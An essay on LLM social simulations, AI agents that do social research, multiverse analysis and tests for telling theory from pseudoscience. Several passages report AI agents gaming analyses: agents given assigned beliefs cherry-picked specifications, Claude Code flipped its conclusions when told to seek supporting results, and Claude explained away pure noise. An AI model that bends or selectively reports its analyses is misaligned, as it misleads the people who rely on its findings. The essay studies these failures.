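Explanation is the most demanding use of a simulation, because the simulation has to produce the right outcome for the right reason. In a review, Larooij and Törnberg argue that validation is the central challenge for simulated societies. Older simulations with hand-written rules were already difficult to check against reality. LLMs make the agents more lifelike but harder to validate, because the models are opaque and culturally biased, and their output varies randomly and is sensitive to prompts. Many studies nevertheless rely on human judges to rate whether the agents' conversations are believable.

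In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) point out that an agent can sound convincing while making its decisions in the wrong way. They add that much of social life does not happen through conversation. Voting rules, prices and recommendation systems affect what people can do and see. If a simulation leaves these factors out, researchers may attribute their effects to the agents.

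*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) distinguishes a simulation's ability to reproduce a pattern from the plausibility of its mechanism. A simulation and a society can produce the same pattern by different processes, just as a calculator and a child can reach the same answer differently. A simulation that only reproduces a pattern shows one way the pattern could arise. To explain the pattern, researchers also have to say which parts of the simulation correspond to which causes in the world, and give evidence for the match.

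Suppose 70 percent of replies on a social media site go to people on the same political side, and two simulations reproduce this figure. In one, agents look for posts they agree with. In the other, agents reply to whatever they see, but the site mostly shows them posts from their own side. The first simulation predicts that showing everyone an equal mix of posts from both sides would change little, and the second predicts that it would lower the share to about 50 percent. Because both simulations reproduce the current figure, that figure gives no reason to prefer either prediction. The site's operators could test the predictions by showing the equal mix to a random group of users, or by recording how often people scroll past posts they disagree with.

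Changing the payoffs, as Bin Tareaf did, is one way to test Törnberg and Uitermark's worry that LLM agents simply act out findings from their training data. An agent that responds to its situation should behave differently when the incentives change. An explanation would need to pass both this test and an audit, and then correctly predict what happens when somebody changes the real society.

Simpler models can come closer to this standard. Bin Tareaf ran the shared-pot game with a much older model, whose simulated players give more when others give more. Their contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent of their money, much like those of real people, while only one of the 11 LLMs showed a decline. The older model's rule is simple enough to state in a sentence, and researchers can test it by asking people how much they would give if the others gave a certain amount.

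## AI systems that do social science themselves

In most of the studies so far, people chose the question, designed the study and interpreted the results. AI agents (LLMs that can write and run programs and act on the output) can now do all of this. It is less clear whether they can improve theories. Mökander and Schroeder wrote in 2021 that AI lacked three capabilities it would need to do so. They treated each capability as a matter of degree, and thought it would be enough for AI to match an adult human.

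### The three missing capabilities

Semanticization is the ability to form concepts in words and turn them into something a computer can work with. Agents can now do much of this. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for a large US investment fund and asked whether daily trading volume had changed, without defining volume. Ninety agents counted dollars and found that volume grew by about 6 percent a year, while 60 counted shares and found that it fell by almost 5 percent. Both answers can be right because the share price rose, but a researcher would still have to decide which measure suits the theory.

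Human teams also disagree about measures, so the agents' disagreement does not put them below human level. Their response to other people's work is more worrying. After seeing five highly rated reports, 62 of the 87 agents that had used one measure of market efficiency switched to the measure used in those reports. Gao and Xiao describe this as imitation without independent evaluation.

Transferability is the ability to apply in one context what was learned in another. In 2021, IBM trained a separate version of Watson for each task, but that limit has largely gone. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had the same kind of agent analyse data on immigration, coffee, teenagers' mental health and gut bacteria, and reviewers found no major error in most of the analyses.

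Agents still seem to do better on well-studied topics. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) measured how close 981 economic policy papers, written by agents for a University of Zurich project, were to existing economics research. An LLM judge gave higher scores to papers in crowded areas, though it may be biased toward familiar topics. Zampa found no such pattern among 41 papers by people, but that is a small sample.

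Generativity is the ability to create new concepts and models and improve on them. Mökander and Schroeder borrow a standard for it from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who thought that students unable to think of three sensible explanations for a correlation should choose another profession. LLMs easily produce explanations, but the explanations also have to be sensible. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Anthropic's model Claude a dataset of pure noise, and it produced a plausible explanation for every spurious finding.

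The evidence that agents can do original work is weaker than the evidence for the other two capabilities. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers considered the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, but rated their novelty and generality low. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that worked on the same topics as two papers on AI. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' attempts and rejected both, partly because they saw no novel contribution. Seven papers are too few to establish a limit on agents' originality, and the two rejected ones were about AI rather than society.

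### A system that tests its own hypotheses

*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) presents a system that needs only a short description of a social situation. GPT-4 proposes an outcome, some possible causes and a way to measure each. The system turns these into a structural causal model, a set of equations that state which variables affect which others. This model determines what the experiment has to vary and how to analyse the results. The system then creates LLM agents with different values of each cause, lets them talk, asks them what happened and estimates each cause's effect on the outcome.

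For "two people bargaining over a mug", the system chose three possible causes of a deal. It ran all 405 combinations of values for these causes (9 × 9 × 5).

| Proposed cause | Values tried | Effect on the chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's budget | Nine amounts from $3 to $25 | +3.7 percentage points per dollar |
| Seller's minimum price | Nine amounts from $3 to $25 | −3.5 points per dollar |
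| Seller's love of the mug | Five levels from none to extreme | −2.5 points per level |

The first two effects follow almost entirely from the instructions. If the agents kept to their limits, they could make a deal in only 45 of the 81 combinations of budget and minimum price, or 56 percent. They made one in half of the simulations. The equation also describes bargaining poorly. When the seller wants at least $20, it implies that raising the buyer's budget from $3 to $7 makes a deal 15 percentage points more likely, though no deal is possible in either case. The effect of love is more interesting because it remains when the minimum price is held constant, but it is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

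The system would need data from people at the stage where it runs the experiment. Researchers could pair up real buyers and sellers, assign budgets and minimum prices at random, and pay them according to the deals they make. Since researchers can't tell a seller to love a mug, as the system tells an agent, they might give some sellers the mug a month earlier, then use a questionnaire to check that these sellers had become more attached to it. If attachment made real deals less likely at the same minimum price, the system would have produced a useful hypothesis. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the step from simulations to people still has to be taken.

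Their auction shows why choosing the right variable matters. Three agents with budgets between $50 and $350 bid for a piece of art. Here the researchers themselves chose the possible causes of the final price, which were the three bidders' budgets. An extra dollar in any budget raised the price by about 30 cents on average. But according to auction theory, the price should be close to the second-highest budget, because the bidding stops when only one bidder is left. With budgets of $100, $200 and $300, the price should be about $200, and raising the top budget to $350 should not change it. When the researchers used only the second-highest budget as the cause, it explained 98 percent of the variance in price. They say their system could have found this variable by testing enough causes, but they did not show this.

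In a third scenario, a judge set bail for someone accused of tax fraud. Only the defendant's criminal record had a significant effect. When the researchers let the causes interact, the record's effect was no longer significant, but the interaction between the defendant's remorse and the judge's workload was (p = 0.047). A system that could choose between these analyses after seeing both could report either finding.

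### Papers from a single prompt

*The Paper Factory* (Engzell and Wilmers, 2026) presents a team of LLM agents that can produce a complete quantitative social science paper from one prompt. The system relies on researchers writing down the rules of thumb they use when they analyse data. Engzell and Wilmers think such agents can make risky ideas easier to pursue, allow more robustness checks, and force scholars to spell out what makes research valuable. They also see problems with the quality of the papers and doubt that scientific institutions are ready for them. They conclude that researchers should adopt norms that make the use of these tools observable, auditable and accountable, rather than ban the tools or deny what they can do.

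The Zurich project gives some idea of the quality of papers written this way. Its LLM judge compares papers in pairs and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess. The human papers average 1743 and the AI papers 1263. By the usual Elo formula, the judge would prefer a paper with the average human rating to one with the average AI rating about 94 percent of the time. The comparison is demanding because the human papers come from top economics journals.

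People also seem to add something when the task is checking research. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of assessing whether social science results can be reproduced and found that, in the words of their title, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*.

Pardo-Guerra describes systems like Engzell and Wilmers's as awe-inspiring, but doubts that they can go beyond the patterns and biases of their training data. The low novelty ratings fit this view but do not prove it, since most papers by people are not very original either.

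### Illusions of understanding

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued that AI tools can create illusions of understanding, in which scientists believe they understand more than they do. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), Crockett applies two of these illusions to social science.

An LLM's output reflects the views of its engineers and of the people represented in its training text. Scientists under an illusion of objectivity overlook this and assume the LLM extracts the truth from data or published papers. Automation may then entrench the dominant views while making them harder to notice.

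Researchers have an illusion of exploratory breadth when they mistake the questions their tools can handle for all the questions they could ask. Suppose a sociologist wants to know why people in one neighbourhood never call the police. AI agents can analyse every available survey and crime record in an afternoon, but they cannot live there for a year and earn people's trust. If quick studies crowd out slow ones, sociologists may publish much more about the neighbourhood and still not learn why its residents never call. Crockett fears scientific monocultures, in which a narrow set of methods and questions dominates, and thinks funding from technology companies makes them more likely.

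The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents vary their methods. All 150 agents that studied the investment fund fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the period-to-period changes that are common among human researchers. But in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found plenty of variety when two agents, Claude Code and Codex, tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Codex's methods were as varied as those of human teams with the same data, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses. Both agents varied less than the human teams in how they combined survey questions into a single scale of support, and Alizadeh and colleagues suggest this is because the teams drew on more varied theories.

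Using a variety of methods does not answer Crockett's point about questions, since a thousand analyses of immigration and welfare all address the same topic. Engzell and Wilmers may be right that cheap agents will encourage risky ideas, but if agents score best in crowded fields, researchers who want high scores have a reason to stay in those fields.

Crockett uses machine learning to study social media and does not reject automation. The essay recommends tools built for specific tasks, open models with documented training data, and continued support for ethnographic work.

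### Checking published claims cheaply

The best argument for automated analysis is that it can expose weak findings. Researchers have to choose a sample, a measure of the outcome, control variables and much else. Each combination of choices is called a specification, and a multiverse analysis runs every defensible one to see how often the finding holds. This is slow to do by hand. Even with the original data and code, human teams in one project took an average of 13 days to reproduce an article and check its robustness.

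Gao and Xiao's *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covers 324 papers about 13 natural experiments, which are events such as rule changes that affect some firms but not others. For each paper, AI agents rebuilt the data, tried to reproduce the main result, and listed defensible alternatives for the most important choices. They fixed this list before estimating any alternative. They ran 62,409 specifications in all.

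The agents reproduced 42 percent of the main results. On average, 68 percent of a paper's specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 25 percent also reached p < 0.10. For 23 percent of the claims, no specification met both criteria. For 16 percent, a single choice largely decided whether the claim held.

A true effect can lose significance when a specification adds noise or changes what it measures, as Gao and Xiao point out, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of the claims are false. If an effect did not exist, about 5 percent of specifications should reach p < 0.10 in the published direction by chance, well below the average of 25 percent. However, the original researchers may have published a result because it was significant in their data, and similar specifications run on similar data will tend to reproduce it even if it arose by chance.

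Some failures also come from missing details. The agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers, and they reproduced the results of those papers much more often. In the immigration study, both agents that Alizadeh and colleagues used could reproduce an earlier paper's coefficients once they had its code. With only a description of the methods, they almost never matched the exact figures, though they got the direction and significance right about 70 to 80 percent of the time.

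A list of choices can also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that in another study of AI analysts, about a third of 1,120 recorded decisions did not fit the researchers' fixed categories. Even so, readers learn much more from a multiverse analysis than from a single specification, because it includes the failures along with the successes.

### Why thousands of tests produce false findings

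The same agents can run thousands of analyses and report only the successes. Suppose they test 10,000 hypotheses about society, of which 100 are true. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, 5 percent of the false hypotheses will pass by luck. Suppose also that each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect. The share of significant findings that are false is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 9{,}900}{0.05 \times 9{,}900 + 0.80 \times 100} = \frac{495}{575} \approx 0.86$$

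More false hypotheses will pass if the agents can try several specifications for each hypothesis and keep the best. With ten independent attempts at the 5 percent significance level, a false hypothesis has a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing at least once. Specifications that use the same data are not independent, so the chance would be lower in practice.

| Procedure | True findings | False findings | Share false |
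|---|---|---|---|
| One specification per hypothesis, fixed in advance | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| Best of ten independent specifications | 100 | 3,973 | 98% |
| One fixed specification, then a second test of the successes on new data | 64 | 25 | 28% |
| One fixed specification for 200 hypotheses, half of them true | 80 | 5 | 6% |

Fixing the specification prevents the 40 percent error rate but still leaves 495 false findings if the agents test every idea they can generate. The agents also have to fix a short list of hypotheses, or report how many they tested and require stronger evidence for each. The last row shows what a good theory could contribute if it helped researchers pick 200 hypotheses that included all the true ones.

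A reader cannot easily spot this kind of selection in a finished paper. Miao and colleagues assigned some AI agents the belief that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and assigned others the opposite belief. Each agent ran 100 specifications on the same data and reported one. The two groups tended to report opposite effects, and the gap between them was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link. Across all four topics in the study, 86 percent of the reports passed an AI review of their methods. One analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

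The agents' notes show how this happened. When a simple regression gave a negative effect, an agent with anti-immigration beliefs accepted it, while one with pro-immigration beliefs attributed it to differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. Either decision is defensible, but each agent questioned only the result that contradicted its assigned beliefs.

Alizadeh and colleagues found no such effect when they gave newer agents an anti-immigration belief. The agents changed their methods, but their estimates and conclusions stayed much the same. This may be because they did not have to pick a single result to report. A direct instruction to look for supporting results did more harm. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 10 to 90 percent. Checking the code would not have revealed the problem,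 because the bias was in how the agent interpreted its estimates.

Miao and colleagues propose reporting an "m-value", the probability that a defensible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. To estimate it, they have agents with various beliefs run many analyses and record them all. Among the human analyses of immigration, 13.5 percent fell in the most extreme 5 percent of the range. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) objects that this estimate depends on which analyses the agents happen to try. Its method reruns the same agent with the same instructions on resampled data with no real effect. If the agent still reports p < 0.05 in 40 percent of these runs, such a p-value from it is not strong evidence.

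*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) lets agents search freely for a method, logs every attempt, and then tests the chosen method on held-out data. In its example, the agents looked for ways to combine economic forecasts and found some that beat the benchmarks of an earlier study. This approach suits forecasting better than the study of causes.

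## Tests that separate theory from unfounded claims

As AI agents make findings easier to produce, readers need better ways to decide which ones to believe. Philosophers have tried to tell science from its imitations since ancient Greece, a task they now call the demarcation problem. Their answers help in judging trained models, but researchers also need standards for labels, leakage and baselines.

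### From Popper to Hansson

In *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories* (1962), the philosopher Karl Popper recalled telling the psychologist Alfred Adler, in Vienna in 1919, about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory that feelings of inferiority explain much of human behaviour. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that it had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold. He came to think that Adler's theory could fit anything people did. It could explain that a man who drowns a child needs to prove he dares to commit a crime, and that a man who dies trying to save one needs to prove he dares to attempt the rescue.

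Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars near the sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it. He also thought that a successful prediction counts in a theory's favour only if it was risky, meaning that people who did not know the theory would have expected something else.

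A trained model easily passes Popper's test of falsifiability, since every held-out case could prove it wrong, but an explanation of why the model works may not. Suppose a model predicts votes from tweets, and an analyst believes that hobbies have become signs of party identity. If the model gives "hunting" a large weight, the analyst says that hunters are showing which party they support. If the weight is zero, the analyst says that hunters are hiding their politics from their neighbours. Because the theory fits both results, it fails Popper's test as Adler's psychology did, however accurate the model is.

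A little arithmetic shows why risk matters, although Popper himself thought that no amount of evidence makes a theory probable. If $T$ is a theory, $R$ a rival and $E$ a result, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(R)}$$

Suppose the hormone theory and a rival theory about grooming both make it 95 percent likely that a model can tell gay faces from straight ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a high AUC leaves the odds between the theories unchanged. Now suppose researchers measure hormones at birth and find they predict adult orientation. If this result was 80 percent likely under the hormone theory and 10 percent likely under the rival, the odds in favor of the hormone theory rise eightfold.

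Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, argued that scientists rarely abandon a theory just because a fact contradicts it. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers might suppose that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, in which scientists protect a core of assumptions and revise others. A programme is progressive if it leads people to discover facts they did not expect. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return 72 years later, and it did. In a degenerating programme, supporters only adjust their theories to fit known facts. Lakatos accused Marxists of this because they had explained the workers' rising living standards and the revolution in backward Russia only after the event.

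Lakatos added that Newton's theory gains no support each time another dropped stone falls. By this standard, a model's high accuracy on held-out photographs from the same dating site adds little support to a theory of faces, because those photographs are the same kind of evidence as the ones used to train it. Researchers who retrain a model whenever its accuracy drops, and find a new explanation for each drop, may keep the model useful without improving any theory.

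Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argued that no single criterion separates science from everything else. Popper's criterion counts the views of astrologers and people who think the Earth is flat as scientific, as long as they name some observation that would change their minds. A rule that science consists of well-tested claims also fails, because it excludes a physicist's new conjecture and includes carpenters' well-supported claim that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint. Laudan wanted people to drop the word "pseudoscience" and ask whether a claim is well founded. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, most people who work on the question today agree that Popper's criterion fails.

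For trained models, Laudan's advice means judging a paper's score separately from its explanation of the score.

Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pseudoscience, wants to keep the word because supporters of a pseudoscience shield it from contrary evidence. By his definition, a claim is pseudoscientific if it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge now available and belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. Applying this definition to a model of personality requires someone who knows personality research, because the model's code and score are not enough to go on. The definition also can't be used to judge a new measure if nobody yet has reliable knowledge of what the measure captures.

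### REFORMS and Pardo-Guerra's conditions

Nineteen researchers from computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and health research have agreed on a more practical standard, a checklist called REFORMS. It applies to any study that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) released a first version, *reforms*, and *Science Advances* published the final one, *REFORMS* (2024).

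Researchers who use the 32-item checklist state which population their claim is about, how the outcome they predict may differ from what they want to study, and where they don't expect the finding to hold. If they use school grades to study academic performance, for example, they should say what grades don't measure. They also justify their baselines, since a new model can easily beat an old one that was tuned less carefully. And they explain why each input is legitimate. The health technology company Epic, for example, supplied American hospitals with a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One input was whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics, but doctors typically prescribe those after they have diagnosed sepsis.

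Some evidence suggests that checklists change what researchers do. About half of the papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 came with code and data. The next year the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended sharing them, and the proportion rose to over 75 percent. Some of the rise might have happened without the checklist.

But REFORMS covers what researchers report, and a study can satisfy every item and still be wrong about causes. No item requires researchers to describe a mechanism. Kapoor and colleagues also exclude simulations from its scope, and they let researchers and referees decide whether it suits work with general-purpose models such as LLMs.

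Pardo-Guerra sets three conditions that machine learning would have to meet to transform the social sciences, and he thinks it meets none of them yet. Researchers would have to derive new categories from the analysis itself, not just new measures of old concepts such as class. The field would need communities of researchers who can validate the claims without merely extending what they already believe. Researchers would also have to connect the patterns to mechanisms that explain them.

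These conditions apply to a whole field, and only the one about mechanisms works well as a test of a single study. For example, a study can improve the theory of class without inventing a category. Communities can also endorse unfounded claims. According to Andrews and colleagues, a former Nazi scientist and a British eugenicist founded the journal *Mankind Quarterly* in 1960, and it kept eugenics research in circulation. A community is a useful check only if it includes people who doubt the claim and can examine the data.

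### Six tests and five cases

Together, these sources suggest six tests for a claim that rests on a model:

1. The researchers have defined the construct and shown that their measure captures it. Jacobs and Wallach supply the checks, and REFORMS asks researchers to report any mismatch.
2. The score is free of leakage, and the model beats a simple baseline. REFORMS covers both, and Kapoor and Narayanan's review of leakage explains why they matter.
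3. The researchers have tested rival explanations, as Andrews and colleagues demand of studies that read character from faces.
4. The result holds in another population or period. REFORMS asks for evidence of this.
5. The theory has predicted something that people did not already know. This test comes from Popper and Lakatos.
6. Someone has named a mechanism that an intervention could refute. Pardo-Guerra asks for the mechanism, Popper for the possibility of refutation, and Hofman and colleagues for forecasts of what happens when somebody changes the situation.

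Critics were demanding mechanisms long before machine learning. Andrews and colleagues quote the ancient physician Galen, who complained that physiognomists took a hairy chest as a sign of a hot temper but never explained what caused the link.

The table applies the tests to five cases. The last column contains a hypothetical claim that a careless researcher could draw from the finding that GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98 percent of the time.

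| | Criminality from faces | Photo Big 5 | Fragile Families Challenge | Judges and mug shots | Simulated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Faces reveal a tendency to commit crime | Personality shapes careers | These lives are hard to predict, even with good data | Judges jail scruffy defendants more often | Self-interested people learn to cooperate |
| Valid measure | No: the label was a criminal record | **Disputed:** scores match questionnaires only weakly | Partly: some outcomes were noisy | Yes: the label was the judge's decision | **Disputed:** agents may not stand in for people |
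| Sound score and baseline | **Disputed:** the photographs may have come from different sources | Partly: pay gaps survive adjustment, but the scores explain little | Yes: the best models barely beat four variables | Yes: similar results in reserved data | Not tested against people |
| Rivals tested | No: clothes, age and expression remain | **Disputed:** employers may prefer certain faces | **Disputed:** weak theories, thin data or chance | Mostly: drug use and class did not explain it | No: a list in place of a paragraph changed the result |
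| Holds elsewhere | Not tested | Not tested: only American MBA graduates | Partly: Dutch births were also hard to predict | Not tested: one county | No: other models missed the human range |
| New prediction | No | **Disputed:** recruiters' stereotypes could also explain the match between traits and jobs | No: the low scores surprised people, but no theory predicted them | Yes: new raters confirmed two features | No |
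| Refutable mechanism | No | Partly: several suggested, none tested | None claimed | Partly: altered faces swayed volunteers, but nobody tested judges | No |

Accounts differ on where the photographs in the criminality study came from. Andrews and colleagues say they were all government identity photographs. The philosopher Catherine Stinson, in an essay republished by The Next Web as *What facial recognition and the racist pseudoscience of phrenology have in common* (2021), says that the convicts' pictures were mugshots and the others came from work websites. If Stinson is right, the network may have learned to recognise the source of each picture, and its 89.5 percent accuracy is not evidence about faces. The claim is unfounded either way. According to Stinson, the researchers later admitted that treating convictions as criminality was a "serious oversight", but still assumed that criminals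 have abnormal personal traits.

It is harder to say whether the study is also pseudoscience. Under Hansson's definition, an unfounded paper is pseudoscience only if it is part of a wider doctrine. Andrews and colleagues think this one is, because they see the same inference from faces to character in many recent studies and in centuries of physiognomy. Someone who considers the paper an isolated mistake would call it bad science.

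Hardly beating a simple baseline usually counts against a study's claim, but it supports the conclusion of the Fragile Families Challenge. Salganik and colleagues used the contest to find out how predictable the families' lives are, and they concluded that the best models hardly beat a baseline of four variables. This conclusion is also risky in Popper's sense, because a team could refute it by building a much better model from the same data.

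The study of judges does best, though its finding might not hold in another county or courtroom. A court could test the proposed mechanism by having judges decide a random half of cases without seeing the defendant. If well-groomed defendants were as likely to go free in those cases as in the rest, the judges' reaction to their appearance could not be the reason they go free more often.

Adding up the passes in each column would be a mistake. A claim with an invalid measure is poorly supported even if it passes every other test, because the other results are then not about the thing it claims to measure. Philosophers who favour long lists of criteria have had the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a compilation of 70 criteria from 21 published lists, and a proposal to weight each criterion, but says that nobody has a principled way to choose the weights.

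### Good research that would fail

Much respected social science would fail some of these tests. *REFORMS* cites Lundberg and colleagues' finding that none of the quantitative papers published in a top sociology journal in 2018 defined the quantity being estimated in enough detail. Liu and Salganik spent 13 months checking the code for a special issue about the Fragile Families Challenge but, according to Kapoor and colleagues, could reproduce the results of only seven of the 12 papers.

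A failed test is a reason to make a weaker claim or collect more evidence, not to dismiss most of sociology as pseudoscience. Some claims don't need every test. For example, a survey that reports a fall in turnout needs a valid measure and a good sample, but no mechanism. As in the audits that Ye and colleagues propose for simulations, the tests should be stricter for causal claims than for descriptive ones, and stricter still if somebody plans to act on the claim.

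Requiring every theory to identify a mechanism would have excluded even Newton's. As Laudan points out, Newton admitted that he did not know what causes gravity. But his theory implied what would happen if something changed, such as how a planet's path would bend if another body came near. The test should require a theory to have implications of this kind.

Critics can also misapply a good test. Popper wrote that Darwinism was not a testable theory, and biologists answered that natural selection had passed many tests in the field and the laboratory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he withdrew the claim in a 1977 lecture, though he still thought the theory was difficult to test.

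### Room for exploration

Lakatos warned against judging young research programmes too quickly, because they may take decades to predict anything new. He did not think it dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as its supporters keep the record of its failures public. Applying all six tests strictly to first attempts would have stopped a good deal of useful work, probably including the early trials in which people tried to name the features a network had detected in mug shots.

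REFORMS makes some allowance for this. Kapoor and colleagues accept that researchers may start from a dataset and look for questions it can answer, or alternate between data and theory until they have a hypothesis to test on new data. They ask only that researchers say which approach they took, and they do not require strict adherence to every item.

This leniency has limits. Physiognomists have been at work since ancient Mesopotamia, so their programme is hard to call young, even if the neural networks are new. The leniency also covers only exploratory work, in which a sociologist can leave the cause of a pattern open. Andrews and colleagues argue that acting on a model's output amounts to accepting a causal interpretation of it. If a bank turns down Black applicants because a model rates them as risky, it is treating the applicants as the cause of the pattern. The bank's own history of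 refusing loans to Black people, or of charging them different rates, might explain the pattern just as well.

### Whether "phrenology" is a useful insult

Critics often dismiss face-reading software as phrenology, the old practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. Bunk's *Algorithms Associating Appearance and Criminality Have a Dark Past*, an excerpt from Stinson's essay, calls this comparison "a dead-end". Stinson objects that it does not specify what is wrong with the software. Critics could mean that the software does not work, or that nobody should use it even if it does.

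People rejected phrenology for reasons that few would accept now, so its history does not help to separate theory from unfounded claims. Some objected that giving each mental function its own place in the brain denied the unity of the soul. The French physician Pierre Flourens damaged the brains of rabbits and pigeons and concluded that mental functions are spread across the brain. Later researchers discredited his results, and neuroscientists now commonly assume that particular circuits handle particular functions.

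Stinson argues in The Next Web that software for spotting criminals from their faces stigmatises people the police already watch too closely. Stinson also argues that if faces held signs of criminality, the many people who looked for them would have found some. This second argument is weaker, because Francis Galton had no neural networks and far fewer photographs, and a search can miss a small effect.

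The complaint about the insult seems right, though, and the tests offer one way to address it. A critic who says that the label recorded convictions, or that nobody controlled for clothes, gives the researchers something specific to answer. Andrews and colleagues use the word "physiognomy" freely, but they explain which inference fails and why, so the complaint applies less to them.

The tests cover only the empirical half of Stinson's distinction, since a model that passed all six could still do harm.
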